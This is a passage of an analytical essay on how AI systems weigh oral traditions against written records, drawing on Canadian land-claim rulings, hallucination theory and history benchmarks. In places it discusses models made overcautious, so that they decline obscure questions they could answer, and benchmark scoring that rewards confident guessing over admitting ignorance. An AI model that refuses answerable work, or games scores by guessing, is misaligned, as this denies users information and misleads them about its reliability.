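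The third premise needs evidence about the system's motive, or whatever serves as a motive in a program. Discounting a story because it has passed through forty tellers isn't prejudice if the system also discounts a manuscript that forty scribes have copied in turn. A researcher could test for prejudice by giving a model the same account twice, attributed once to an elder and once to a magistrate, while keeping the speaker's motive and distance from the event the same. Models' preference for institutional sources suggests that many would believe the magistrate more.

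Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, judge how a system's outputs function, without assuming that it believes anything. This seems right for oral sources, since an elder is no better off when a machine discounts his word for a bad reason than when a person does. Some people will object that a program can't be prejudiced because it has no attitudes, but this matters more for blame, which would fall on the developers.

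The fourth premise is close to Fricker's definition, so few people would reject it. But it only prohibits believing people less than their evidence warrants, which is different from believing one person less than another. Someone who accepts all four premises could still give the song a credence of 20% and the report 60%, as long as the difference comes from the evidence.

### Equal scrutiny and equal credence

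Fairness requires equal scrutiny, which means asking the same questions of every source and applying the same standards to the answers. Because the answers differ, equal scrutiny will often lead to unequal credence, meaning more confidence in some sources' claims than in others'.

| Question | The officer's report | The woman's song |
|---|---|---|
| How did the account get there? | Through an elder and an interpreter, 80 years after the flood | Through several generations of singers |
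| Did anyone gain from it? | The elder's village wanted the riverbank | Possibly, if people sang it during the dispute |
| Could people who knew better correct it? | No, because it was in English in a government file | Yes, if people sang it in public |
| Have the words stayed the same? | Yes, since 1930 | Unknown before the first recording |

The report is stronger in the last row, and the song may be stronger in the third. A historian who asked these questions only about the song would miss the weaknesses of the report.

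Written sources regularly fail such checks. S. Percy Smith's book about the Great Fleet was in print for decades before anyone traced its sources and found only fragments. Literate eyewitnesses can also be unreliable. Henige mentions a famous dispute over a 1908 baseball game. Later the same day, players and spectators could not or would not remember what had happened.

Writing justifies more confidence in some documents because it can preserve an account that people later try to suppress. Henige points out that we know of rulers such as Hatshepsut and Caligula, whose successors tried hard to erase them, only because the record was not entirely oral. But this protection starts only when somebody writes the account down, so it makes a letter from 1850 more credible than a song first recorded in 1975 and does little for a report that an officer wrote 80 years after the flood.

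### Exempting a tradition from criticism

Some scholars make the opposite mistake and, out of respect, decline to question a tradition. Donald Bahr and his co-writers, who published traditions of the O'odham people of Arizona, assumed that no teller had ever intentionally falsified a story, whether for other O'odham or for a white recorder. Henige objected that this assumes far too much. The same claim about the writers of any archive would be extraordinary, and there is no reason to think tellers are more honest than writers.

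Exempting an oral account from contrary evidence also disadvantages its tellers, because a system that won't let any finding lower its confidence in the account shouldn't let one raise it either. Chief Nookmis's account of the Cascadia earthquake gained credibility because geologists did not contradict it when they could have.

A system can't exempt every tradition from doubt, because some traditions contradict each other. Suppose two villages each say they settled the riverbank first, and the system gives each account a probability of 80% out of respect. The probabilities add up to 160%, but they can't exceed 100% because the accounts can't both be true. The system could avoid this by staying silent, but then it would treat a well-supported account the same as a poorly supported one.

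### The 1991 trial

Canadian courts have had to apply these ideas because many Aboriginal peoples claim rights that date from before they kept written records. The courts use "oral history" to cover both traditions and living memory. In the best-known case, *Delgamuukw*, hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en claimed 58,000 square kilometres of northwestern British Columbia. Each Gitksan House, a group whose membership passes through the mother, has an adaawk, a collection of sacred traditions about its ancestors and territory. The Wet'suwet'en have the kungax, a song, dance or performance that ties them to their land. Both peoples perform these at feasts, where anyone can dispute a detail.

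After a 374-day trial, the province's chief justice, McEachern (1991), found in *Native Land Claims in British Columbia* that the chiefs' early ancestors had lived mainly in or near several villages. He dismissed the claim to own the whole territory. He had admitted the adaawk and kungax as evidence because there was no other way to prove the two peoples' history, but he then gave them no weight except to confirm what other evidence had already shown.

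*Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling on the final appeal, sets out the trial judge's reasons for discounting the oral traditions. He thought that they were not "literally true", mixed fact with belief and included some mythology. In his view, the group that verified them was too small to represent even the wider Indian community, and the traditions lacked detail about the particular lands.

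These are reasonable concerns, but they apply to documents too. A fur trader's journal can mix observation with belief, may have had no reader who could correct it, and may contain nothing about who owned which valley. McEachern seems to have been much less demanding of historians. "I accept just about everything they put before me," he wrote, in a passage that Coast Mountain College's *Indigenous Sovereignty* reproduces from a book by the historian Robin Fisher. Fisher thought the judge misunderstood historical method and had given "ill-considered nonsense" more weight than careful research. In *Judging History*, Fisher also sided with critics who objected that the judge had admitted oral testimony and then dismissed it.

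Giving a source no independent weight means setting its likelihood ratio at 1 before examining it, which can decide a case. Roness and McNeil explain in *Legalizing Oral History* that claimants must show that they more probably than not used and occupied the land. Suppose other evidence makes it 40% likely that a House occupied a certain valley, and its adaawk is three times as likely to describe the valley if the House lived there than if it didn't. Counting the adaawk raises the credence to 67% and the House wins, whereas under McEachern's rule the credence stays at 40% and the House loses. But if the judge had examined the adaawk and found a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, the credence would have reached 46%, and the House would have lost after a fair hearing.

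The outcome of the trial doesn't show how far McEachern disbelieved the chiefs. He also held that colonial laws had extinguished Aboriginal rights before British Columbia joined Canada in 1871, so the claim to those rights would have failed even if he had believed every adaawk.

### What "equal footing" meant in 1997

On appeal, Chief Justice Antonio Lamer wrote that courts must adapt the rules of evidence to place oral histories on an "equal footing" with historical documents. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial, partly because the chiefs had changed their claims since the first one. Lamer required courts to give oral histories the same scrutiny as documents, but he did not find that the adaawk and kungax were accurate, and he accepted that a new judge might reach some or all of McEachern's findings again.

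Lamer also answered McEachern's reasons for excluding the chiefs' sworn statements about their boundaries. McEachern had objected that neighbouring peoples didn't know about the boundaries. Lamer replied that oral histories concern particular places and families, so outsiders may well not know them. This is a good answer, because outsiders' ignorance is weak evidence against an account they probably wouldn't know even if it were true. Lamer also dismissed the objection that the boundaries were in dispute, since people rarely go to court over a claim that nobody disputes.

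McEachern also doubted the chiefs' objectivity because they and their ancestors had been discussing land claims for many years. Lamer pointed out that the discussions had lasted so long because the province refused to recognise Aboriginal title. He added that an oral history survives only if people talk about it, so a court that distrusts histories because people have talked about them could never accept one. This is a persuasive reason to hear the evidence, but it doesn't show that decades of legal argument left the accounts unchanged. Somebody who wants to know how accurate they are should still look for versions recorded before the dispute.

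Part of Lamer's reasoning concerned rights. He argued that if courts refused oral evidence, peoples without written records would face an impossible burden of proof and their rights would be worthless. That is a strong reason for a court to change its rules, because it has to decide who holds the land, but the argument doesn't make any past event more likely. An AI system answering a question about history doesn't have to award the land to anyone, so it can report a credence of 46% without turning it into a yes or no.

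The feasts may deserve more credit than McEachern gave them. The chiefs had divided their claim into 133 territories, so a House that exaggerated its share would often have been claiming a neighbour's land. A neighbour at the feast had every reason to object. But nobody there had a similar reason to object if the outer boundary of the whole claim was too wide. The feasts are therefore better evidence for the boundaries between Houses than for the outer boundary.

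### A credible witness and a failed claim

In March 1988 Grand Chief Michael Mitchell of Akwesasne, a Mohawk community, crossed from the United States into Canada with blankets, bibles, motor oil, food, clothing and a washing machine. Customs agents charged him $142.88 in duty. He argued that the Mohawks had an Aboriginal right to bring in goods duty-free for their own use and for trade with other First Nations.

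In *Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada set limits on what "equal footing" required. Judges may admit oral histories that are useful and reasonably reliable, but can still exclude them if they would do more to prejudice the case than to prove anything. A witness must be a reasonably reliable source for the people's history but needs no special guarantee of reliability. Judges should not reject an account merely because it contains myth or lacks detail. But equal footing means "equal and due treatment", and courts should not strain oral evidence to support more than it reasonably can.

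Mitchell had learned his community's history from an early age. The trial judge believed him, and the Supreme Court saw no error in that. The evidence showed that trade was central to Mohawk life and that Mohawks sometimes travelled north across the St. Lawrence River. Mitchell lost because the evidence did not show that they had carried goods across the river to trade before Europeans arrived.

The written evidence failed the same test. A lower appeal court had relied on a book by the historian D. K. Richter as evidence that the Iroquois traded in copper from the north shore of Lake Superior. The Supreme Court pointed out that Richter wrote only that they prized such copper, not that the Mohawks got it directly from their northern neighbours. Richter placed their long-distance trade along an east–west line. The Supreme Court had accepted the chief as a credible witness and rejected an overconfident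 reading of a scholarly book, as equal scrutiny should allow.

Lawyers still dispute how to apply these rulings. *Cowichan Tribes et al Admissibility of Oral History Evidence* (Sharvit and Wilson, 2026) discusses a 2022 decision in which the Musqueam Indian Band defeated an attempt to exclude most of its witnesses' oral history evidence. An AI system doesn't need a rule for excluding evidence, because it can read a doubtful account and give it little weight.

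### Disagreement among scholars

Henige worried that courts and scholars had become too trusting of oral tradition. He pointed to the 1997 ruling's phrase about statements passing along "an unbroken chain across the generations". Lamer used it to explain why oral histories are hearsay, but it does make transmission sound more secure than anyone had shown. Henige also argued that if traditions on the Northwest Coast had survived unchanged, there would be almost no territorial disputes there, when in fact they are everywhere. This shows that the traditions can't all be intact, but some may still be accurate, since one side in a dispute can be right.

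The anthropologist Alexander von Gernet made a more moderate criticism in a 1999 book chapter on oral traditions in Aboriginal litigation. He argued that courts should test oral traditions as critically as documents and look for independent support. He also wrote a report on the strengths and limits of oral traditions for a later land case, and the federal Department of Justice contributed to the report (von Gernet, 2007). The government was a party to that case, so his conclusions deserve the same scrutiny as those of an anthropologist working for the claimants.

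Two other anthropologists, Dara Culhane and Julie Cruikshank, criticised the 1991 judgment from the other side. Their main works on the subject predate Henige's article, so they address his general position rather than his particular arguments. In *The Pleasure of the Crown* (1998), Culhane argued that McEachern's supposedly neutral reasoning rested on colonial assumptions about Aboriginal societies. Cruikshank objected to treating oral tradition as a store of facts for outsiders to extract, because its meaning depends on who tells it and why. The legal scholar Clay McLeod went further in 1992, warning that Canadian rules of evidence were becoming "tools of oppression". In a thesis on three Crown expert witnesses, Banks argues that the witnesses ignore current anthropology and deny the cultural and historical context of oral histories of place.

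These critics help explain how an unfair standard can look like ordinary caution. They don't show that any particular adaawk is accurate, which would take early recordings or outside evidence. Von Gernet's proposal is closest to equal scrutiny, provided courts don't demand outside support for oral accounts while accepting documents without it. If they did, they would return to McEachern's rule, under which an oral account can only confirm what a judge already believes.

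### Traditions with other purposes

All this assumes that a tradition is meant as evidence about events. The 1997 ruling quotes a 1996 report by Canada's Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples that describes Aboriginal oral tradition as "less focused on establishing objective truth". People may tell a story to teach a listener, bring someone into the culture or support a family's claim to authority. On this view, assigning a credence to such a story misunderstands its purpose.

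Palmer (2000), in *Evidence "Not in a Form Familiar to Common Law Courts"*, found the 1997 ruling troubling for a related reason. Lamer had called the moral content of oral histories "tangential" to a trial's purpose of finding out what happened, although that content is one of their central features. Given that purpose, a court may have to treat moral content as tangential, but an AI system does not, because a user who asks what a song means may not want to know whether the flood in it happened.

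*Listening for a Change* notes that oral history can prove past events, show what a group makes of its past, or do both. In the Delgamuukw trial, the Gitksan offered their adaawk as evidence that they had used and occupied the land, and the Wet'suwet'en offered their kungax as evidence that the land was central to their culture. A kungax can be excellent evidence of that even if nothing in it happened, because the fact that people perform it helps show what the land means to them.

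If a tradition makes no claim about events, it is a mistake either to fact-check it or to use it as proof of what happened. Someone who answers a geologist's doubts about a song by saying it isn't that sort of evidence can't consistently cite the song to establish who settled a valley. An AI system should first work out what the teller was claiming and what the user wants to know, and give a credence only where there is a claim to assess. The community's rules about who may repeat the song are separate from whether it is true.

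### Epistemic injustice in generative AI

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extended Fricker's idea to systems that produce text and images. It described four kinds of injustice. A system can amplify existing prejudice against certain speakers, or people can use it to fabricate testimony that discredits them. It can also misrepresent experiences that its training data barely covers, and give people worse access to knowledge because of their language or position. The paper's real examples show that such harms can happen, but not how often models discount a sound oral account, or by how much.

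In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compared the strength of 7,613 living languages, measured by number of speakers and how well they are being passed on, with their presence on the web and in other digital collections. They call 27% of the languages "Invisible Giants" because they have many speakers but almost no digital presence, and argue that models therefore treat these speakers unjustly.

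The gap in digital presence is real, but some of the figures are doubtful. Khanna and Li describe about 2,000 languages with millions of speakers as invisible, although only a few hundred languages in the world have even one million. Their category includes any language above the median for strength and below the median for digital presence, and a language can meet those criteria with far fewer than a million speakers. They also report that 60% of languages are above the median for strength, when at most half can be.

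More importantly, they did not measure whether models believe anyone less. They say a model would process a statement in Swahili less well than the same statement in English and so treat the speaker as less reliable. That is plausible, but misunderstanding a statement is different from disbelieving it. A model that misunderstands a Swahili speaker needs better language skills. If it understands her but still doubts her because she speaks Swahili, it has something like a prejudice. If she never appears in the training data, the model has no testimony of hers to discount.

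Lockwood argues mainly from the principle that all knowledge comes from some point of view, so no system can be neutral, and developers should include more perspectives and let people contest them. More perspectives would help a model find accounts that it now misses. But accounts can differ in reliability even though each has a point of view, and the officer and the elder could both be wrong about the flood. Lockwood's best evidence is that some diagnostic tools missed liver disease in women twice as often as in men. Researchers could measure that because they knew which patients were ill. For most oral traditions, nobody has a comparable record of what happened, so it is much harder to tell whether a low credence is unjust.

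Karnatak and colleagues describe their framework as normative and say it is not a validated measurement tool. They hold that people can justifiably rely on a system only if it communicates its limits, lets them inspect and challenge its answers, and treats users and affected communities as legitimate sources of knowledge. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. By that standard, a system that presents the village's flood as established fact out of respect for the elder would still fail, because it would hide the limits of its knowledge.

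## How language models perform where records are thin

When a user asks why a village moved uphill, a model has to recall a page that may have appeared only once or twice in its training text, then judge how far to trust it. Researchers have often measured recall and found it poor for rare facts. They have hardly measured how well models judge what to trust, because for most traditions nobody has a set of correct answers to score them against.

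### Why rare facts are hard to learn

Long-tail knowledge consists of facts that appear rarely in a model's training text. On a graph of how often each fact appears, a few famous facts form a peak and the rest form a long, low tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts this knowledge into four overlapping kinds: little-used languages and dialects, cultures with few pages online, specialist fields, and events too recent or too poorly digitised for most of the web to cover. The village's flood belongs to at least two of these kinds.

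During training, thousands of pages about a famous battle push the numbers inside a model in the same direction. One page about the village gives them a few small pushes, which later pages on other subjects can undo. The model can also reduce its average error by learning what is usually true. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may call a peasant because that is a likely guess. Similarly, a model might say the village moved because of war if most villages in its training text moved for that reason.

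Rare names are also difficult for language models. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and a common English word is often a single token, while a name from a small language may take several. Systems often discard the least likely tokens at each step of writing an answer, and these may include part of the correct name.

Later training that penalises wrong answers heavily can also make a model too cautious, so that it declines obscure questions it could have answered. When asked for the date of the flood, a model can therefore fail by inventing one or by refusing to give one it has learned.

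### What the facts seen only once reveal

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that the initial training of language models leads to some hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of the year in which some village was founded, and 200 of them concern villages that come up only once. An estimate devised by Alan Turing uses that share to predict that about 20% of new statements of this kind will concern villages the training text never mentioned. A model that imitates the text faithfully will name a founding year for such villages about as often as real writers do, but it will nearly always be wrong because it has nothing to base the year on. This doesn't mean that the model must be wrong about the villages it saw once.

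Kalai and Vempala give the example of everyday posts about who ate what, where and why. If half of these posts appear only once in the training data, a model that imitates them faithfully should invent the facts in about half of the posts it writes.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and to training text that sometimes contains "I don't know". If each question has one right answer, then with a probability of at least 99%:

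error rate ≥ S − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Suppose a language model is trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20% of them have a question that appears with an answer only once in the data. Each question has 364 possible wrong answers. If the model has no miscalibration, its error rate is at least 18%, which is the 20% minus 0.5% for the number of wrong answers and 1.5% for the number of training examples.

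The formula guarantees much less for small topics. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90%, so the formula allows an error rate of zero. It also guarantees nothing for yes-or-no questions such as "Did a flood drive the village uphill?", because they have only one wrong answer, which makes the second term 200%. It could cover "In what year did the village move?", which has many possible wrong answers.

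The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is true and that nothing else in the text helps with the answer. Neither assumption holds for village histories. Real text contains errors, which would make a model's answers worse. But a model that has learned that the village stands beside a river can do better than chance on a question about floods. *Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, reports that Kalai and Vempala also considered a weaker assumption, which allows some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, within a limit.

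If five websites copy the officer's three lines, the flood no longer counts as a fact seen once, and a model will probably recall it more reliably, even though the evidence for it is as thin as before. A model's success at recalling a claim is therefore a poor guide to whether the claim is true.

### Why a calibrated model can still say "I don't know"

In their 2023 paper, Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" to mean, roughly, that statements a model gives a certain probability appear that often in real text. The paper's title may therefore seem to rule out an honest system that is well calibrated in a different sense, but it does not. Calibration in their sense is a property of a model that imitates writing, and companies change it when they train the model further to answer questions.

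A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as an imitator of text, but it could still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense if its stated confidence matched how often it was right.

Models also invent answers about facts that are not rare. They have often invented book titles, even though most books appear on the web several times, in catalogues and on their authors' pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This matters for oral tradition because a model could invent a convincing book as the source of the flood story.

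### Scoring that rewards guessing

Companies could train models to admit ignorance, but the tests they use to compare models mostly discourage it. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. If it guesses September 10, it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while if it admits it doesn't know, it scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses gets a higher score than one that admits ignorance.

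Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" might still score lower under its scoring guide than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

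Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple check, in which the model answers twice and stays silent if the two answers disagree. Their scores imply these percentages of right and wrong answers when the questions mentioned no penalty:

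| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models. But it also removed some right ones, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank every model lower for using it.

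The researchers then stated the stakes in the question. The models declined to answer more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. When the penalty for a mistake was equivalent to 3 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. At that penalty, answering was worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, but fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. This is direct evidence of overconfidence. Developers have since released stronger models, which may score better.

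### Tests of history

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, August 2024) tested seven models on roughly 36,000 facts about more than 600 past societies. A typical question asks whether a society had writing in a certain period. The possible answers are present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, where "inferred" means scholars have only indirect evidence.

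The researchers averaged each model's success rates on the four answers, so that guessing would score 25%. Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest, at 33.6%, and GPT-4-Turbo highest, at 46%. Without the averaging, a program that always answers "present" would score 47%, because that was the correct answer to 47% of the questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* also lists the share of questions each model answered correctly, which ranged from 39% to 53%. Two of the seven models scored below 47% on that measure.

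Most models had particular trouble with Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, where historians often depend on oral tradition. GPT-4-Turbo scored 38.0% on Oceania and 42.6% on sub-Saharan Africa, but 49.2% on Latin America. Yet it scored only 44.4% on Europe, which has far more written history than most regions. It also did better on the period from 8000 to 6000 BC (55.3%) than on the last 500 years (38.7%). The amount of text about a society therefore isn't the only influence on these scores. Hauser and colleagues suggest that recent history is more complex, and questions about very early societies may be easier.

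Companies have long since replaced all seven models, so these figures are out of date. The answer key also came from published scholarship, mostly in English, so the test could not include traditions that no scholar had written about.

### Longer answers and the value of a source page

A user who asks what a village tells about its past needs several facts, and a model can omit some and invent others. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the songs a singer had nominated for an award. It scored each answer by combining the share of its items that were right with the share of the correct items it included. If the true list has five items and a model gives four, of which two are right, those shares are 50% and 40%, and the combined score is 44%.

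No model scored above 37% when it answered without a separate reasoning stage, and every model was more accurate when it reasoned first. The questions covered popular subjects such as sport, film and politics, and all the answers were on Wikipedia, so a test on village traditions would probably be harder.

Every model scored much higher when the researchers supplied the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. This suggests that the models could organise facts well but had trouble recalling them. Supplying the page is also a best case for search, since a real search has to find the right page, and there may be no such page for the flood.

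### Recognising an answer and explaining it

Multiple-choice tests can make a model look better informed than it is. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues worked with native speakers of Igbo, which about 30 million people in Nigeria speak, to write 296 questions about subjects such as kinship, funerals, proverbs and oral tradition. They asked each question in English and in Igbo, with and without four answers to choose from.

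LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 99.0% when given choices in English, and AfriqueQwen 14B, a model with extra training on African languages, scored 99.5%. In Igbo, their scores fell to 46.1% and 74.4%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell by only 1.1 points.

The researchers also had models explain their answers to a fifth of the questions in their own words, and a native speaker scored the explanations. The explanations were poor in cultural accuracy and detail, even in English. Switching to Igbo mainly made the language worse, and for most models it did not significantly lower the scores for accuracy and detail. A model can apparently pick the right meaning of a proverb by ruling out the wrong options, even if it can't explain the proverb. The eight models were mostly older or smaller, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's best systems perform, but multiple-choice tests may overstate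 any model's understanding.

Uzor and colleagues also tried using a language model as the judge. It agreed with people about language quality but failed on cultural accuracy. Developers who use models to grade answers about oral tradition may therefore reward answers that are fluent but wrong.

### Which language should a user ask in?

Asking a model in the community's own language could help, because people may have written about its traditions mainly in that language, but it could also hurt, because models are generally better at English. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects using 13 languages and about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

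Researchers asked language models questions about local culture and general questions that need no local knowledge, each in English and in the local language. They then estimated how much changing the language affected the models' ability on each kind of question. On general questions, the models almost always did better in English. On local questions the results were mixed, and the local language did best when it was Chinese or French.

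In Telugu and Nepali, for example, a model has on average about a 54% chance of correctly answering a general question that it has an 80% chance of answering correctly in English. For a question about local culture with the same 80% chance in English, the figure falls only to about 75%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local language gives better access to local knowledge, but that the models' weaker command of it hides the advantage. They found the same pattern in 98% of the model and language combinations they compared.

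The conclusion depends on questions staying equally difficult when translated. A local question may become harder in English, for instance if an unfamiliar spelling makes a name hard to recognize. That would reduce English's usual advantage and produce the same result even if the model had no better access to local knowledge. Either way, it makes sense for a user to ask in both languages and compare the answers, though two answers from one model are not independent evidence.

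### Having a fact and using it

Models sometimes leave out or contradict facts that they can give when asked directly. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) summarises TALES, a large study of this problem by Bhagat and colleagues, in which 108 people from 71 regions of India checked 540 model-written stories about Indian communities. They found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories. Yet models correctly answered about 77% of direct questions about the same cultural content in English, and about 60% in Indian languages.

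Ignorance of some facts could explain both percentages, so they alone don't prove that the models failed to use what they had learned. Suppose a story mentions eight cultural details and a model has a 77% chance of getting each one right. The chance of at least one mistake is then 1 − 0.77⁸, which is also 88%. Better evidence would come from asking each model about the details it got wrong in its story. Rathore, Bhagat and colleagues concluded from their questions that missing facts do not explain most of the errors.

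*Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Hmong, whom Chinese officials call Miao. The models answered yes-or-no questions about ties across the border and, separately, open questions on the same subjects. Their open answers often described a people as if it belonged to one country, even when the model had confirmed the tie. This happened in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese ones. The study found the same gap between direct and open answers in three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

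A yes-or-no question states the connection, so a model that tends to agree can answer correctly without having learned it. An open answer may also omit a fact for lack of space. But the large difference between the two models suggests that how they described these peoples mattered, not only the length of the answer.

A model could make the same mistake with the village's history. It may correctly answer "one" when a user asks how many people recorded the flood, but leave that out when it writes the history. An AI system could therefore ask itself direct questions, such as who recorded each claim and when, and compare the answers with its draft before finishing.

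Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, searched inside small open-weight models, most of them with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for answers the models had failed to give. In a substantial fraction of failures, they could decode the first token of the correct answer partway through the computation, although the model then wrote something else. When they strengthened the correct token at the last step, most of the models chose it in most of their failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Finding a trace of an answer inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model could have given it.

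### Three Indian traditions

Rathore's own experiment is much smaller than TALES but deals with traditional stories and poems themselves. He asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories from the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Some prompts were in English and others in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. He ran each prompt three times and collected 54 texts.

He then used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The models' texts were closer to English translations of the tradition he had asked for than to translations of the other two. But texts for different traditions also resembled one another, with similarities between 0.52 and 0.66, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Rathore takes this as a sign that the models partly blend the traditions.

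| Tradition | Similarity to the originals, English prompts | Similarity, regional-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rajasthani | 0.730 | 0.468 |
| Tamil | 0.616 | 0.504 |
| Bengali | 0.665 | 0.393 |

The drop may come from how Rathore measured similarity. His reference texts were all in English, and the program he used to compare texts was trained mainly on English, so it may give a faithful story a low score if the model answers a Hindi prompt in Hindi. Translating every text into English before comparing them would help settle this. Rathore treats the high Rajasthani scores with caution, because names such as "Pabuji" and "Marwar" appear in both the prompts and the originals and could raise the similarity. Each figure for a regional language is also based on only six texts.

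A story could score perfectly on this measure and still not be authentic. A model could reproduce the names, setting and mood of the Pabuji epic but invent an episode that no singer has performed.

### Uncertain memory and uncertain evidence

A model can be uncertain about the flood because it doesn't recall what the sources contain, or because the sources are inconclusive. Finding the right page reduces the first kind of uncertainty, but even a historian who has read every source would still face the second.

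Suppose a model half remembers a page about the flood. It gives a 70% chance that the page quotes a survivor's letter, which would justify a credence of 80% in the flood. Otherwise the page repeats a school booklet, which would justify only 20%. Its credence should be

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

If it then looks up the page, its credence should move to 80% or 20%. The remaining doubt comes from the letter or the booklet, so reading the page again will not remove it.

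Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal an uncertain memory, because its answers will vary. That is why the check of two answers worked in the 2026 experiment. But consistent answers show only that the model's memory is stable, so the check would miss a mistake that many books repeat. For example, so many retellings name Abu Bakr II as the Malian king who sailed into the Atlantic that a model might give that name every time, and the answer would pass the check.

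A specialist who has studied the Haudenosaunee League for years and remembers the evidence well may consistently give one part of the eclipse story a credence of 30% because the evidence supports no more. If a model gives the same 30% because it barely remembers the League, its figure is right by accident and will not change appropriately when a user supplies a new manuscript.

HiST-LLM tested whether models could tell when scholars have direct evidence for a feature and when they only infer it. With the inferred cases removed, models had to choose only between present and absent, and the best one scored 63.2%, where guessing scores 50%. The models therefore struggled with more than judging the quality of the evidence.

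### Measuring calibration without settled answers

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the usual way to measure calibration. Testers ask a model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage, then compare that confidence with how often the model is right. This requires an answer key, which exists for a person's birthday but not for the claim that an eclipse won over the Senecas.

Some claims about a tradition can be checked, such as whether people tell a story today and when somebody first recorded it. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 language models about his own life and used his knowledge of it to find their mistakes. A community could test models on its stories in the same way, keeping the answers private and deciding which subjects to leave out. This would measure how well a model reports what people tell, but not whether the events happened.

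For the events, one substitute is traditions that researchers later confirmed or refuted, such as the Cascadia stories and the Great Fleet. But those cases aren't typical. Suppose 30 of 100 traditions are true, and researchers confirm 12 of the true ones and refute 7 of the false ones. Of the 19 settled cases, 63% are true. A system that learned from them to give every tradition a 63% chance of being true would look perfectly calibrated when tested on those cases, although only 30% of all 100 traditions are true.

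There are also few settled traditions to test a system on. If a calibrated system gives 60% to each of 20 traditions, anywhere from 8 to 16 of them could easily turn out true by chance, so the result would hardly distinguish it from a system that should have said 45% or 75%. With a list of 500 settled traditions, which nobody has, the range would narrow to about 56% to 64%.

A model's training data may also include the outcome. Geologists date the Cascadia earthquake to January 1700, so a model's high credence in Chief Nookmis's account may reflect the geology rather than good judgment about oral evidence. A fairer test would ask the model for credences before an excavation or archive search and score them afterwards. Researchers would have to record the failures as well as the striking finds.

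Testers could instead choose events with both an oral account and a reliable written record, give the model only the oral account, and score its credence against the record. Changing the names would make it harder for the model to recognise the event. This method could supply many more cases, but the events that officials wrote down may differ from those they ignored, so a system that does well on battles and successions could still misjudge a village's flood.

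### Expert opinion and consistency

Another substitute is to compare a model's credences with specialists' credences. Specialists disagree even about well-documented societies. Hauser and colleagues mention that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population range from 50 million to more than 150 million. If ten specialists gave the eclipse story credences between 5% and 40%, a model that gave 90% would need to produce evidence they had missed. A credence of 20% would fall within their range, though all ten might be wrong.

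Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they rely on the same source. When historians of New Zealand still accepted Smith's Great Fleet, a model scored on agreement with them would have done best by giving that account a credence close to 100%. The choice of experts also matters, because a panel of university historians would leave out a community's own tradition-keepers, who may know unpublished versions.

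The spread of opinion is most useful for testing whether a model describes a dispute accurately. If some specialists date the League to the twelfth century and others to the sixteenth, an answer that gives only one date misreports the state of knowledge even if that date is right, so a tester can mark the error without settling the dispute.

Consistency tests don't need an answer key or a panel. A model shouldn't be more confident that a flood drove the village uphill in 1850 than that a flood drove it uphill at all. Its credences in accounts that contradict each other shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Seeing an obvious copy of an account shouldn't change its credence either, though repetition has misled models before.

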